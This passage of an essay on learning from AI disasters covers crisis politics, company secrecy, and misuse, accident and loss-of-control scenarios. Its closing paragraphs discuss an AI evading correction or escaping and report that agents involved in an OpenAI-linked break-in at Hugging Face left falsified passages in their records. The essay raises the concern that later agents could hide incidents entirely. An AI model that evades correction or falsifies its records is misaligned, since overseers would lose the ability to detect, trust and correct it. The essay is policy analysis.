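A crisis can also leave the parties less willing to cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure over COVID-19 partly on the dispute about the virus's origin, which let governments accuse one another instead of admitting a shared weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the world did not ban the riskiest virus research afterward, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory accident. They also recall that the United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because the attacks gave an opportunity to officials who already wanted to do that.

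An AI disaster may increase support for AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria a warning must meet to produce useful action, including that people turn against further AI development. After a cyberattack, companies can argue that defenders need better AI, and a military that sees AI win a battle will want more of it. Some of this happened in July, when Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for openness and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. At the September hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would let China take the lead.

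Secrecy may be the most serious problem, because outsiders depend on AI companies for evidence. Japanese scientists could analyze the ash from the Bravo test without American help, but nobody could have reconstructed the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they drafted their report, though they stand by its conclusions.

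A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggests that the law should force companies to accept inquiries like those into air crashes when an incident is serious enough. Such inquiries would help, especially if courts start making developers pay for damage, because liability gives a company a reason to hide incidents as well as to prevent them.

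### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, would teach different lessons depending on the harm. Cyberattacks are usually survivable, and the company that runs the model can sometimes identify the model's role. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation in which its model Claude had done most of the work on its own. People are most likely to react when an attack disrupts daily life. The 2021 attack on the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline caused shortages and prompted a White House response, whereas a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours drew little attention abroad. The likely response to AI cyberattacks is better defenses and action against the attackers, with few limits on AI itself.

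People would certainly notice an engineered pandemic, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped cause it. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of AI's involvement. AI would also help develop treatments, so many people would probably conclude that the world needed more AI.

Accidents, in which AI malfunctions and nobody intends harm, offer the best prospects for learning. If faulty AI systems froze markets in several major economies, all of them would be harmed, and financial regulators already exist to respond. Slow adoption would help because less would depend on AI when the first accidents happened. But the causes would be hard to trace. Yudkowsky and Soares note that detailed crash investigations have helped keep fatal accidents in American aviation below one per 20 million flight hours, and AI developers cannot yet explain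 a failure in comparable detail. Regulators could still learn which uses of AI fail most often, even if nobody could explain an individual failure.

Loss of control, in which an AI acts against its developers' wishes and evades correction, is the hardest AI failure to learn from. A weak system's escape would be survivable but easy to dismiss as a laboratory problem, while a superintelligence's escape might not be survivable. The most useful warning would come from a system that is strong enough to frighten governments but that people could still bring back under control. If the trend that METR measures continues, AI may not stay in that range of capability for long.

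A more capable system might also be better at hiding what it had done. The falsified passages that investigators found after the Hugging Face break-in were small, and OpenAI had kept enough of the agents' reasoning for outsiders to study. If later agents learn to falsify their records more thoroughly, an incident could go unnoticed.
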